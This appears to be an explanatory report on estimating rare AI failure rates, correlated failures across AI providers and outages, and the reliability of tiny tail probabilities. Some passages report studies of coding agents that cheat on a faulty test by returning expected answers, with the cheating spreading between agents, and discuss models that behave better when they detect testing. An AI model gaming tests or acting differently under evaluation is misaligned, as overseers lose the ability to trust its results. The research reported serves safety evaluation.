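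Conventional software, such as flight software, normally does the same thing each time it gets the same input, so its failures are rare because the inputs that trigger them are rare. A language model draws each token (a word or piece of a word) at random from a list of probabilities, so it may answer the same question safely 9,999 times and harmfully once. A tester with access to the model can also read those probabilities, so even a run without a failure provides information about how likely a failure was. Researchers have used this information to build several new estimators.

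### Rare answers to the same question

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to five open models, 10,000 times each. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests on a single try, but to 74% of them at least once over 10,000 tries. It looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B with few tries, but less safe after about 1,000 tries per request.

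Importance sampling can estimate a rare failure rate with fewer runs by drawing answers from an altered copy of the model that misbehaves more often. The resulting estimates mostly agreed with those from direct sampling and required 10 to 20 times fewer runs. About 500 runs were enough to estimate failure rates near one in 10,000.

Direct sampling can't check the method much below that level. One harmful answer in 10,000 tries is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about one in 400,000 to one in 1,800, and the comparison excluded requests for which direct sampling found no harmful answers. The method still produces estimates for those requests, including a rate of five in a trillion for Phi-4 on one of them, but the study doesn't show whether that estimate is right to within a factor of a thousand.

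Such a failure rate also applies only to one exact wording of a request. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to trick the target model. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated rate rose from about one in eight million for the original wording to 28% for the worst rewording. Direct sampling confirmed that the rewordings with high estimates produced harmful answers after fewer samples.

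In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) estimate probabilities as low as one in a billion. They can check these estimates because they chose events whose true probability they could calculate. In most cases, the event is that a particular token appears somewhere in a short text. At every step before the token appears, they record the probability the model assigns to it coming next. The sum of these probabilities, averaged over ordinary runs, is exactly the chance that the token will appear. Even runs in which the token never appears contribute to this average, so they know the rarest of these probabilities to within about 1%.

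Their estimator, iterative unalignment, gradually adjusts the model's weights until the event becomes common, then corrects for the adjustment with importance weights. A penalty makes the adjusted model less likely to produce the event in only a few of the possible ways. They tested the method on 319 events with two small models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2. For GPT-2 events with probabilities between one in a billion and one in ten million, 95% of estimates from 128 runs after training were typically within a factor of about 15 of the true probability. For events rarer than one in ten million, the method used over 800 times less computation than plain sampling, even counting the computation used for training.

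The method saves less compute as the event becomes more complicated. For the rarest event that required three words in any order, with a chance of about four in a million, the method used one-eleventh as much compute as plain sampling. For the most common such event, it used about 146 times as much, because training took far more compute than sampling until the event occurred.

Yang and colleagues also had an unusually good signal to guide their search, because they could make a token appear more often by rewarding the model for giving it a higher probability. There is no equally simple signal for an agent deleting a company's records. They suggest rewarding a necessary step, such as issuing a delete command, and their preliminary experiments indicate that a less precise signal still works but increases the error. Their results are strong evidence that the statistical method can measure rates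 as low as one in a billion, but much weaker evidence that anyone can do this for failures that matter.

Reichherzer and colleagues study failures that are closer to real ones. Their method, ALE, estimates how often a model still fails after fine-tuning, the extra training that developers use to make a failure rarer. In their opening example, the model must write code that compares two secret tokens without leaking information through its running time, and it fails if it writes an ordinary comparison. Two thousand runs typically show no failures before or after fine-tuning, so a tester cannot tell whether the training helped.

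ALE works along a scale on which the fine-tuned model is at −1, the original is at 0, and higher numbers exaggerate the difference between them until failures become common. Over much of this scale, the logarithm of the failure rate happens to follow a nearly straight line. In the example, 124 of 1,024 runs failed at position 4.5, a rate of 12%. The failures also reveal the slope of the line at that point, because the slope equals the average rate at which their log-probabilities change along the scale. ALE then follows the line back down:

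log(rate at target) = log(rate measured) − slope × distance

The fine-tuned model is 5.5 steps away, so if the slope is 1.5, its estimated failure rate is 12% × e^(−8.25), or about 3 in 100,000. Over this distance, a small error in the slope changes the estimate a lot. If the true slope is 10% steeper, the true rate is less than half the estimate.

Of 41 ALE estimates for versions of the model Qwen3-8B, 37 were within a factor of three of direct counts, at rates as low as a few in 100,000. Each estimate used one batch of 1,024 judged runs, while direct measurement can take hundreds of thousands. ALE also needs a preliminary scan of a few thousand runs, which don't have to be judged.

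The same study has the clearest evidence of how importance sampling can go wrong on language models. For one programming task, direct counting found 21 failures, a rate of 1.2 in 10,000. Reweighting the exaggerated model's failures gave an estimate nearly 80 times too low, with a 95% interval far below the true rate. None of the programs that failed in direct testing appeared among the exaggerated model's failures. The misplaced bell curve went wrong in the same way when it missed a second region of failure. Following the slope gave an estimate only 31% too high for this task, but eight times too low for another. Without the direct count, an auditor would not know which estimate to trust.

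### Rare questions among many

Most models face millions of different questions, and only a few of them may trigger dangerous failures. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) estimates the probability that a model will produce an unwanted behaviour in response to each test question. It then uses the ten riskiest questions to forecast how risky the worst question would be in a much larger set.

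The forecast assumes that the logarithm of the highest probability follows a power law as the number of questions grows. Suppose the riskiest of 100 questions has a one in a million (10⁻⁶) chance of a harmful answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by another third with each tenfold increase in questions, the riskiest of 10,000 will have a chance of about 0.2%, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 1.7%. A tester who had asked each of the first 1,000 questions once would probably have seen no harmful answer.

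They tested this on Claude 3 and 3.5 models with questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances, using 100 to 1,000 questions to forecast the highest probability among as many as 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. A developer could use such a forecast as a warning, but it would be a poor basis for guaranteeing that a model is safe.

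Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found a more serious problem when they applied the forecast to real user messages marked as toxic. They measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

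Their explanation is that a larger set of prompts may contain a kind that the test set lacks. In one of their experiments, specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts. A test set of 44 prompts had about an 87% chance of containing none, while the simulated deployment of 891 prompts almost always contained at least one. When the test set contains no attacks, a line fitted to its milder prompts gives no information about how the model responds to attacks.

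Schwarzer and Niekum therefore retrain the model to make the forecast accurate. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small test set and a large deployment set, measure the forecast's error, and adjust the model to reduce it. In a game where Qwen3-0.6B has to keep a password secret, this cut the squared error of the forecast by a factor of about 60, which makes a typical error nearly eight times smaller. The squared error fell by a factor of 14 for an agent that crosses a grid while avoiding traps, and by a factor of about 3 on the toxic messages, where they used a version of the method that changes the model as little as possible.

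A model can also become more predictable by becoming more dangerous. In a trial without safeguards, the forecast improved while the highest chance of leaking the password rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main method blocks adjustments that would make a prompt riskier, and it sharply reduced the highest chance of a leak. Because the risk score covered only the first token, a further test checked whether the model was merely postponing leaks until later in the reply. In 8,064 longer replies, the original version of a larger model leaked the password 388 times and the retrained version never did. By the 3/n rule, that result rules out leak rates above about one in 2,700.

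In *SCARCE*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) estimate the chance of a harmful answer across a whole population of users. They use subset simulation, the method that multiplied the chances of reaching successive water levels in a reservoir. Because conversations have no equivalent of a water level, they use a second AI model as a judge and score each answer by how close the judge's internal representation of it is to those of known failures. For Llama-3.1-8B, their estimates differed from reference values by 2.6% on average.

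That figure is less impressive than it looks, partly because the reference values are themselves uncertain by about 28%. The rarity also comes from an assumption. Between 5% and 25% of hostile conversations produced a harmful answer at a given turn, and the paper multiplies this by an assumed share of hostile users, such as one in 1,000. If the real share is one in 10,000, the estimated failure rate is ten times too high. Ordinary users contribute almost nothing to the estimate, but if they received harmful answers even once in 10,000 turns, they could double the total.

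The agreement is also partly built into the method, which first estimates how often the score passes a threshold, then multiplies by the ratio of the score's precision to its recall, measured on labelled conversations of the same kind. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are real failures, and recall is the share of real failures that are flagged. Their ratio equals the number of real failures divided by the number of flagged answers, so the correction already contains the rate the method is supposed to find. When Wang and colleagues applied the old correction to a different style of attack, the error was about 42%. It fell to 2.9% only after they remeasured the correction on the new attacks.

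The table compares the methods. Its figures for accuracy are not interchangeable, because the studies measured different things.

| Study | Models | Rarest case tested | Accuracy | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | Five open models | About 1 in 10,000 | Mostly close to direct sampling | 10–20 times fewer runs |
| Yang and colleagues | GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2 | About 1 in a billion | Typically within a factor of 15 for 95% of GPT-2 estimates | Over 800 times less computation for the rarest events |
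| Reichherzer and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | A few in 100,000 | 37 of 41 within a factor of 3 | 1,024 judged runs instead of up to hundreds of thousands |
| Jones and colleagues | Claude 3 and 3.5 models | Riskiest of 90,000 questions | Within a factor of 10 in 72% of cases | 10–900 times fewer questions |
| Schwarzer and Niekum | Qwen3 models, a grid agent | Riskiest of about 2,000 tasks | Squared error 14–60 times smaller in the main tests | About 20 times fewer tasks in the main tests |
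| Wang and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | About 1 in 100,000, by assumption | 2.6% from an uncertain reference | About 100 times fewer runs, by calculation |

### Recognising a failure automatically

Nobody can read millions of answers, so all these methods need a program that decides whether an answer is a failure. If that program is wrong more often than the model fails, the estimate mostly reflects the program's errors. Suppose a model fails once in a million answers and the program wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000. The measured rate will be about one in 10,000, a hundred times too high, and about 99% of the flagged answers will be harmless. A tester can correct this by reading the flagged answers. Failures that the program misses are harder to correct for, because they are among the roughly one million answers it didn't flag.

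Yang and colleagues mostly avoid the problem, since a program can detect a token without error. Reichherzer and colleagues use fixed rules and tests that run the code, which work well for programming errors. Jones and colleagues mainly use the probability of one particular sentence or keyword as a stand-in for useful instructions, and they confirmed on a smaller scale that the forecasts still work for any sampled answer containing the keyword. Wang and colleagues rely on AI judges, as do Angell and colleagues, who acknowledge that such judges make mistakes and might not notice harm produced by a sufficiently capable misaligned model.

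Someone also has to define the failure beforehand. This is simple for a leaked password but much harder for an agent that misreads one kind of foreign employment record, because nobody writes a test for that error until someone notices it.

### Test questions and real ones

A model's overall failure rate is an average over everything people ask it. Suppose 99.99% of questions have a one-in-a-billion chance of failure and the other 0.01% have a 1% chance. The overall rate is about one in a million, and almost all of it comes from the rare questions. A tester who measured only the common questions would report a rate about a thousand times too low, even if those measurements were perfect.

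Schwarzer and Niekum tested this assumption most directly. When they drew the test prompts only from the mildest group and the deployment prompts from the others, the original model's squared forecast error rose from about 3 to 14. Retraining with the same split reduced the error by a factor of nearly 60, but required samples of the deployment prompts. A company can take those samples from past use, but it has none from a hospital that will start using the model next year.

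The other studies did less to test their methods on different kinds of input. Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment questions come from the same source. Angell and colleagues successfully forecast the worst case among unseen rewordings, but they divided the rewordings at random, so nearly every request probably had versions in both the data used to make the forecast and the data used to check it. Reichherzer and colleagues use fixed programming prompts, and the example texts that Yang and colleagues print all begin with "Once upon a time". Wang and colleagues tried a second style of attack, but their correction failed until they measured it again.

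### Behaviour in tests and in use

If a model can detect that it is being tested and behaves better as a result, the estimators would correctly calculate a low failure rate in tests. That rate would be little evidence of how the model behaves in use. Running more tests or reading the model's probabilities would not help, because both would still measure its behaviour under test. None of the six studies compared a model's estimated failure rate with its record in use.

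The tests are also much shorter than the tasks agents now do. Yang and colleagues cite the deletion of a production database as an example of the danger, but their longest texts are 50 tokens. Angell and colleagues tested single answers from models that do not reason at length before replying. Long tasks are a particular problem for importance sampling because each run's weight is a product with one factor per token. If the altered model's probabilities differ from the original's by 5% at each token, always in the same direction, the weight changes by a factor of about 11 over 50 tokens and about 10^106 over 5,000 tokens.

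An outside auditor of a closed model would need the developer's cooperation to make these measurements, because Angell and colleagues' method requires the model's weights and ALE requires the full token probabilities of two versions of it. Schwarzer and Niekum say that deliberately causing many severe failures may be dangerous even during an evaluation, so they prefer to extrapolate from milder results.

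Jones and colleagues propose continuing the forecast after release by tracking the riskiest question so far and updating the line as new questions arrive. This reduces the mismatch between test questions and real ones, and it provides far more data than any laboratory could. A service with a billion uses a day has three billion in three days. If its operator could recognise every failure and found none in that time, the upper bound on the failure rate would be one in a billion for the service's actual uses. Monitoring after release suits failures that each do little harm, such as an offensive reply, but it comes too late for an action that nobody can undo, such as an agent deleting a hospital's only copy of its records.

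## Why can reliable AI systems still fail together?

The number of institutions that would fail at the same time depends mostly on whether their failures are connected. One AI model's failure rate, even if measured perfectly, doesn't show whether they are. A mass failure can therefore be a realistic danger in one country and practically impossible in another, even if their hospitals, banks and AI models are equally reliable.

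### A hundred organisations and one provider

Suppose 100 organisations each have a 1% chance per year of an AI failure that stops their work. On average, one fails each year. If the failures are independent, the chance that 20 or more fail in the same year is about 2.5 in 10²⁰.

Now suppose that a tenth of each organisation's risk comes from a provider they all share. The provider has a 0.1% chance a year of a failure that stops all 100 organisations, and each organisation has a further 0.9% chance of failing for reasons of its own. Each organisation's total risk is still about 1%, and an average of one still fails each year. But the chance that 20 or more fail in the same year is now about one in 1,000, because the provider's failure alone would cause it.

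Engineers call this the beta-factor model of common-cause failure, the failure of several components at once through one shared cause. Beta (β) is the share of each component's failure probability, p, that comes from the shared cause. The chance that a system and its backup both fail is then

P(both fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

If a system and its backup each have a 1% chance of failing in a given year (p), and their failures are independent, both fail in the same year about once in 10,000 years. If 10% of each system's failures come from a shared cause that disables both (β = 0.1), both fail about once in 925 years. Adding a second backup, also exposed to the shared cause, improves that only to about once in 1,000 years, and further backups add almost nothing.

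Making each organisation more reliable also does little to prevent many from failing at once. If all 100 cut their own risk of failure from 0.9% to 0.09%, the chance of 20 or more failures stays at about one in 1,000. Halving the provider's failure rate would halve that chance.

The model is crude because it assumes the shared cause stops everyone or no one. A real provider might serve only 15 of the 100, so its failure alone could not stop 20. The yearly count also doesn't distinguish between 20 independent failures that could be spread over twelve months and 20 that happen on the same day because a shared provider fails.

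### Two models that differ only in the worst years

Organisations can also share risks without sharing a provider, for example by using different models trained on much the same data. A copula, the kind of formula Perrier used to link the stages of an imaginary company, can represent these looser links without changing any individual organisation's risk.

Suppose each organisation gets a stress score every year and fails if the score falls in its worst 1%. Any two organisations' scores have a correlation of 0.2. In a normal copula, the scores follow linked bell curves. A Student-t copula multiplies all of these linked scores by one random number, which is usually moderate but occasionally very large. In a year when it is large, it magnifies every organisation's score. The modeller then resets the failure threshold so that each organisation still fails 1% of the time.

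| How the failures are linked | Each organisation's yearly risk | Chance that 20 or more of 100 fail in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 1% | 2.5 in 10²⁰ |
| Normal copula, correlation 0.2 | 1% | About 1 in 2,500 |
| Shared provider, a tenth of the risk | 1% | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Student-t copula, correlation 0.2, four degrees of freedom | 1% | About 1 in 100 |

The two copulas give the same risk for each organisation and the same correlation between every pair of scores, but their estimates of the chance of a mass failure differ by a factor of about 25. The gap widens for rarer events. As failures become more extreme, the chance that a second organisation fails when a first one has failed shrinks towards zero under the normal copula, but never falls below about 13% under this Student-t copula. Data from a few decades of ordinary years would fit either model well, so the estimated chance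 of a mass failure can depend more on the modeller's choice of copula than on the data.

### Failures that cause other failures

A copula describes failures that coincide but not how one leads to another. Modellers represent contagion with a branching process, in which each failure causes R others on average. The first failure causes R more, those cause R² more, and so on, so if R is below 1 the expected total is

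1 + R + R² + … = 1/(1 − R)

The expected total is 2 when R is 0.5 and 20 when R is 0.95. An error of 0.02 in R barely changes the first total, which stays between 1.9 and 2.1, but could put the second anywhere from 14 to 33. If R is 1 or more, a cascade can keep growing until no institutions are left for it to reach.

At R = 0.95, most cascades are also much smaller than the average of 20 failures. If the number of further failures each failure causes follows a Poisson distribution, the usual choice for counts of independent events, about 39% of cascades end with the first failure and 61% involve three or fewer. Rare long cascades account for most of the average. A regulator who had seen a dozen small incidents could easily conclude that failures don't spread much.

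Similar AI systems can raise R. Suppose 100 investment funds each use an agent that sells once prices have fallen by a set limit, and each sale lowers prices by 0.1%. If the limits are evenly spread over a range of 20 percentage points, each sale triggers an average of 0.5 more sales, so R is 0.5. If the agents learned from the same market history and their limits are spread over only 10 points, R is 1. Each agent is as reliable as before, but a small sell-off that would have died out can now turn into a crash.

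Hacker and colleagues warn of this herding but don't measure it. The Bank of England's simulated markets could eventually measure it. For now, the evidence that AI systems make the same mistakes comes mainly from exams, forecasts and job applications.

### The same mistakes from different companies

Institutions that buy their AI from different companies may still make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how 71 models answered more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

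Models from the same company had more errors in common, but so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. Mistakes in the answer key could explain some of the overlap between accurate models, since two models that both gave the right answer would both be marked wrong. If the pattern is real, switching suppliers will add less diversity as models improve.

Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring with real CVs. Each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 firms chose applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used one of the language models, picked at random, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, and the firms were right to agree about them, so the 20% does not measure error. Shared models can also leave applicants better off on average, because those who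 get offers have more to choose from, according to work by Peng and Garg that Kim and colleagues cite.

Shared judgement weakens group forecasts because combining opinions helps only if their errors differ. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) put ten agents running the same model into a prediction market. It reports an average error correlation of 0.68 between copies of a model. By the formula used for weather ensembles, ten such agents are equivalent to only about 1.4 independent forecasters. The market was right on 67.6% of questions, no better than a single agent's 70.2%, and the agents were all right or all wrong together much more often than independent forecasters would be.

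Using models from several companies may not do much to prevent shared failures. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave 568 forecasting questions to older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and found an average error correlation of 0.77. By the same formula, the three are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. But Spiro measures error as the forecast minus the outcome, so an event that nobody could have foreseen makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. The correlation therefore reflects such events as well as shared bias. Spiro also compares the models with human forecasters, whose errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3, but this comparison relies on a separate study.

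Spiro found no clear sign that the models' biases had reached human forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus after ChatGPT's launch. This is only mildly reassuring, because the test had about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. Metaculus forecasters are also much more accurate than the models and have little reason to copy them.

Institutions may still have good reasons to use the same model. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites Kleinberg and Raghavan's 2021 finding that a shared scoring system can look like the best choice to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than less accurate but independent judgements would. A bank that picks the most accurate model gets the full benefit of its accuracy, but other institutions bear part of the cost when they all make the same mistake.

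### Cheating that spreads between agents

AI agents increasingly read and build on one another's work, which gives mistakes another way to spread. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this with programming problems that contained a faulty test, which correct code always failed. Agents could report the fault, or they could break their instructions and cheat by writing code that returned the answer the test expected. Vaid ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents, most of them copies of OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

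When working alone, 7% of agents cheated. When a shared record showed a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated. Catching cheats didn't fully stop the spread. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw a cheat in the record also cheated.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code from six neighbours. One planted agent in each network always cheated, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. When the planted honest agents stayed silent, cheating among the other agents rose from 11% in the first round to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of those without one.

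Copying cannot explain all of the cheating. In the first round, about 21 of the 191 ordinary agents in a network (11%) cheated, but only six agents were next to the planted cheater, so the others must have had another reason. A separate experiment suggests that seeing honest teammates fail was one, since 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the test and none did when the record was empty. The networks therefore combined contagion with a common cause, the faulty test that every agent faced. An estimate of R based on the gap between 44% and 2% would probably be too high, although the experiments that varied only the record show that agents do copy cheating.

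The spread of cheating also varied greatly with the task and the model. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents in the networks cheated. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat 84 times and reported the faulty test every time. But Vaid notes that Hu and colleagues found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. A planner therefore could not apply a value of R measured on one model and task to a hospital's agents.

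### Outages in 2025 and 2026

Provider outages are the best-documented shared failures. The table gives five from a period of about a year.

| Date | What failed | Time to recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 18 November 2025 | Downdetector, during a Cloudflare network incident | About 22 hours |
| 10 June 2026 | Gemini; errors on Claude Haiku 4.5 the same day | About 7 hours; more than 3 hours |
| 3 September 2026 | Claude, Grok and ChatGPT | About 2 to 3½ hours each |
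| 23 November 2026 | Many Claude models | 1 hour 18 minutes |
| 25 November 2026 | ChatGPT and Codex | 4 hours 24 minutes |

People use Downdetector to check whether other services are down. IsDown's *Outage in Ookla* (2025) reports that the site became unreliable because of a fault at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites. Anyone who relied on Downdetector that day to find out what had failed was exposed to the same fault.

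Shorter interruptions are common. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* reports that over 90 days ChatGPT was available 99.64% of the time and Claude's website 99.4%, or about 8 and 13 hours of disruption. Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026) reports that the interface businesses use to connect to Claude was available about 99.05% of the time over an earlier 90 days, or roughly 20 hours of disruption, and calls this substandard for business software. According to IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla*, days of severe disruption to AI platforms rose from 6 in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 in the first quarter of 2026. That count is based on user complaints, so the rise may partly reflect more people depending on these services.

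If ChatGPT and Claude failed independently at the rates Notebookcheck gives, both would be down at the same time for an average of about 11 minutes a year. On the morning of 3 September, their outages overlapped for three to eight times that long. The overlap was 34 minutes if ChatGPT's outage ended with the first fix, or 93 minutes if it ended when OpenAI declared it resolved. This is weaker evidence of a hidden link than it seems, because independent outages that last for hours would produce a long overlap every few years and none in between.

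Some rival AI companies are linked. Anthropic has agreed to use all the computing capacity of Colossus 1, a data centre owned by SpaceX, whose AI business makes the competing chatbot Grok. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* reports that the Claude and Grok outages started seven minutes apart. But Anthropic did not name an outside supplier as the cause, so the two outages may or may not be connected.

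Customers can also spread a failure from one provider to another by switching services. AIxploria's *Gemini Was Down for 7 Hours Yesterday, Then Claude Fell Too* (2026) describes complaints about Claude rising in June as Gemini's users looked for an alternative. If those users overloaded Claude, Gemini's outage caused the backup to fail too. The timing is weak evidence of this, because Claude had problems nearly every other day that month, according to the same article.

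Providers in the same region also face the same physical dangers. Cloudflare's *Shutdowns, power outages, and conflict* (2026) reports that military action affected large cloud providers' infrastructure in the Middle East in early 2026. A contract with a second provider gives little protection if that provider's servers are in the same war zone.

### What limits the spread

Every AI service in the table recovered within about seven hours, so an institution able to work by hand for a day would have got through all of the outages. During an outage of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, the University of Iowa told its staff and students that it had seen no direct effect on campus users, and advised them to use other tools for critical tasks. A provider's failure does not automatically become its customers' failure, although a university can wait for a chatbot more easily than an emergency department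 can.

Fallbacks have to be widespread to prevent a mass failure. In the example of 100 organisations with one provider, at least 81 would need a working fallback for fewer than 20 to stop when the provider fails. If only half had one, 50 would still stop.

Using several providers protects very well against total collapse, but if there are only a few large ones, moderate failures can become more frequent. Suppose the 100 organisations divide equally among five independent providers, each with the same 0.1% yearly chance of failure. The chance that provider failures stop all 100 in one year falls from one in 1,000 to one in 10¹⁵. But the chance that at least 20 stop rises to about one in 200, because any one of the five providers can now cause it. With ten providers, two would have to fail in the same year, and the chance drops to about one in 22,000.

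In most outages, a second provider helps a single organisation. ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Perplexity stayed up while Gemini was down in June. But switching providers would have helped much less on 3 September, as Ticong (2026) points out in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*.

Fast repair can be the most powerful protection against contagion. If a failed institution harms others for as long as it is down, halving the repair time roughly halves R. Starting from 0.95, that cuts the expected total from 20 failures to about 2. Small changes in R can change the total greatly, which makes R hard to use in a forecast but makes modest defences very effective. A shared system can also be quicker to repair, since one fix reaches every customer. IsAIDownNow's *Claude problems on 23 November 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic deployed a fix 18 minutes after the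 trouble began, and that service was normal an hour later. IsAIDownNow's *ChatGPT problems on 25 November 2026* (2026) records a much slower recovery at OpenAI.

Stock exchanges use circuit breakers, which halt trading after a steep fall so that people can intervene before more automatic selling follows. The nearest equivalents in Vaid's experiments with AI agents were warnings. When the honest agents in the networks posted warnings about the faulty test, the cheating rate after three rounds was 12%, compared with 30% without warnings. In smaller teams with one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated when there was no warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

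Clearing the agents' memory also reduced cheating. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap shrank to 39% versus 32%.

The effect of warnings depended heavily on timing. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the record did not say whether the cheat had been accepted, compared with 82% if the record marked it as accepted. Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests, and warning the team before it is accepted. Both steps are practical for software, but a hospital or lender would need its own equivalent of a hidden test, such as having staff recheck a sample of decisions before other agents can learn from them.

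## How far can a calculated tail probability be trusted?

If the 100 organisations in the earlier example fail independently, the probability that 20 or more fail in the same year is 2.5 in 10²⁰. But a one in a million chance that they all share a provider like the one in that example would add about one in a billion to the risk, which is 40 billion times the calculated figure. When a calculated probability is this small, the chance of a mistake in the reasoning behind it is usually much larger.

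### Adding the chance of a flaw

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, express this problem as a formula. A calculation gives the probability of a catastrophe if its reasoning is sound, and the full probability must also cover the cases in which the reasoning is flawed:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

Here X is the catastrophe, A is the claim that the argument behind the calculation is sound, and P(X|A) is the probability of X if A is true.

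Suppose a safety report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion (10⁻⁹). A reader thinks there is a one in 1,000 chance that the report contains a serious flaw, and a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it does. The chance that the report is flawed and the catastrophe happens is then 10⁻³ × 10⁻³, or 10⁻⁶. The chance that the report is sound and the catastrophe happens is only about 10⁻⁹, so the total is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. A better calculation that lowered the report's figure to one in a trillion would barely change the total. The same doubts would hardly affect a calculated risk of 10%.

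A flaw could also mean the report's estimate is too high. But correcting an estimate of one in a billion can lower it by at most one in a billion, and could raise it by much more.

A one in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if all papers received the scrutiny that leading journals' papers do. Errors can occur in the theory, the model or the arithmetic. Lord Kelvin put the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats it. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics but left the contribution of lithium-7 out of their model, and the bomb's yield was 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units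 and another expected metric.

Ord and colleagues apply the formula to particle colliders. A safety analysis assessed whether the RHIC collider at Brookhaven could create "strange matter" that would convert the whole Earth into the same material. Cosmic rays cause similar collisions in space, so the analysis used the survival of stars to put the risk below two in a billion a year. The argument has about 30 steps, so a one in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of at least one error. Tegmark and Bostrom found a gap in the argument after the collider had run for five years. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived.

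For the Large Hadron Collider, Ord and colleagues work backwards from an acceptable risk. If the limit is 1,000 expected deaths and a disaster would kill 6.5 billion people, the chance that the safety report is flawed and a disaster occurs must be below about 1.5 in ten million. Even if the chance of a flaw is only one in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They consider it too bold to assume such a low figure without a substantial argument.

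### Where the risk "if flawed" could come from

That conclusion depends on P(X|not A), the number in the formula that people know least about. If it is one in a million instead of one in 1,000, the total in the first example is only two in a billion.

A flaw in a safety argument removes one reason for confidence but not the others. When Tegmark and Bostrom fixed the gap in the original collider argument, they put the risk below one in a trillion a year, lower than the earlier estimate, so the original conclusion apparently still held.

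The best source for the missing number is therefore evidence that would still hold if the argument failed. A later safety analysis of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider uses a series of arguments, each of which limits the risk that remains if the previous one fails. Physicists expect any such black holes to evaporate at once. If they did not evaporate, they would be dangerous only if they could also shed their electric charge quickly, which current physics makes unlikely. If they could shed it, black holes of a kind that could consume the Earth quickly would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

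Modellers have less evidence about AI failures, but they can often name the most likely flaw in a model and estimate its effect. Suppose a hospital uses two AI providers, and a model that treats them as independent puts the yearly chance that both are down together for more than a day at one in 100,000. The modeller thinks there is a 5% chance that the providers share a hidden dependency and, judging from past failures at cloud companies, that the yearly chance of a joint outage would then be 1%. Including this possibility raises the overall yearly chance to about one in 2,000, roughly 50 times the original figure. The new figure still leaves out flaws that nobody has thought of, including events missing from the model's list.

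Ord and colleagues recommend having other people repeat the calculation, estimating the same risk with independent theories and models, and testing a model's predictions about smaller, more common accidents. They also suggest a "blue team" that tries to assess the risk objectively and a "red team" that tries to show the danger is real, with each criticising the other's work. They think such methods could often cut the chance of error by several orders of magnitude.

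That is plausible only if the checks fail independently. Two arguments can fail together if they share an assumption, just as an AI service and its backup can fail together. A second team would probably have caught the mix-up of units on the Mars spacecraft, but it would not have caught Kelvin's mistake, because no physicist at the time knew about the missing source of heat.

### Heavy tails and short records

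A tail estimate can also be badly wrong because the modeller has misjudged how quickly large losses become rarer. In a heavy-tailed distribution, very large outcomes are rare but contribute much of the total. The Pareto distribution is the standard example:

P(loss ≥ x) = (m/x)^α

Here m is the smallest loss counted and α is the tail exponent. The smaller the exponent, the heavier the tail.

| Tail exponent | At least 10 times the minimum | At least 100 times | At least 1,000 times |
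|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1.5 | 1 in 32 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 32,000 |
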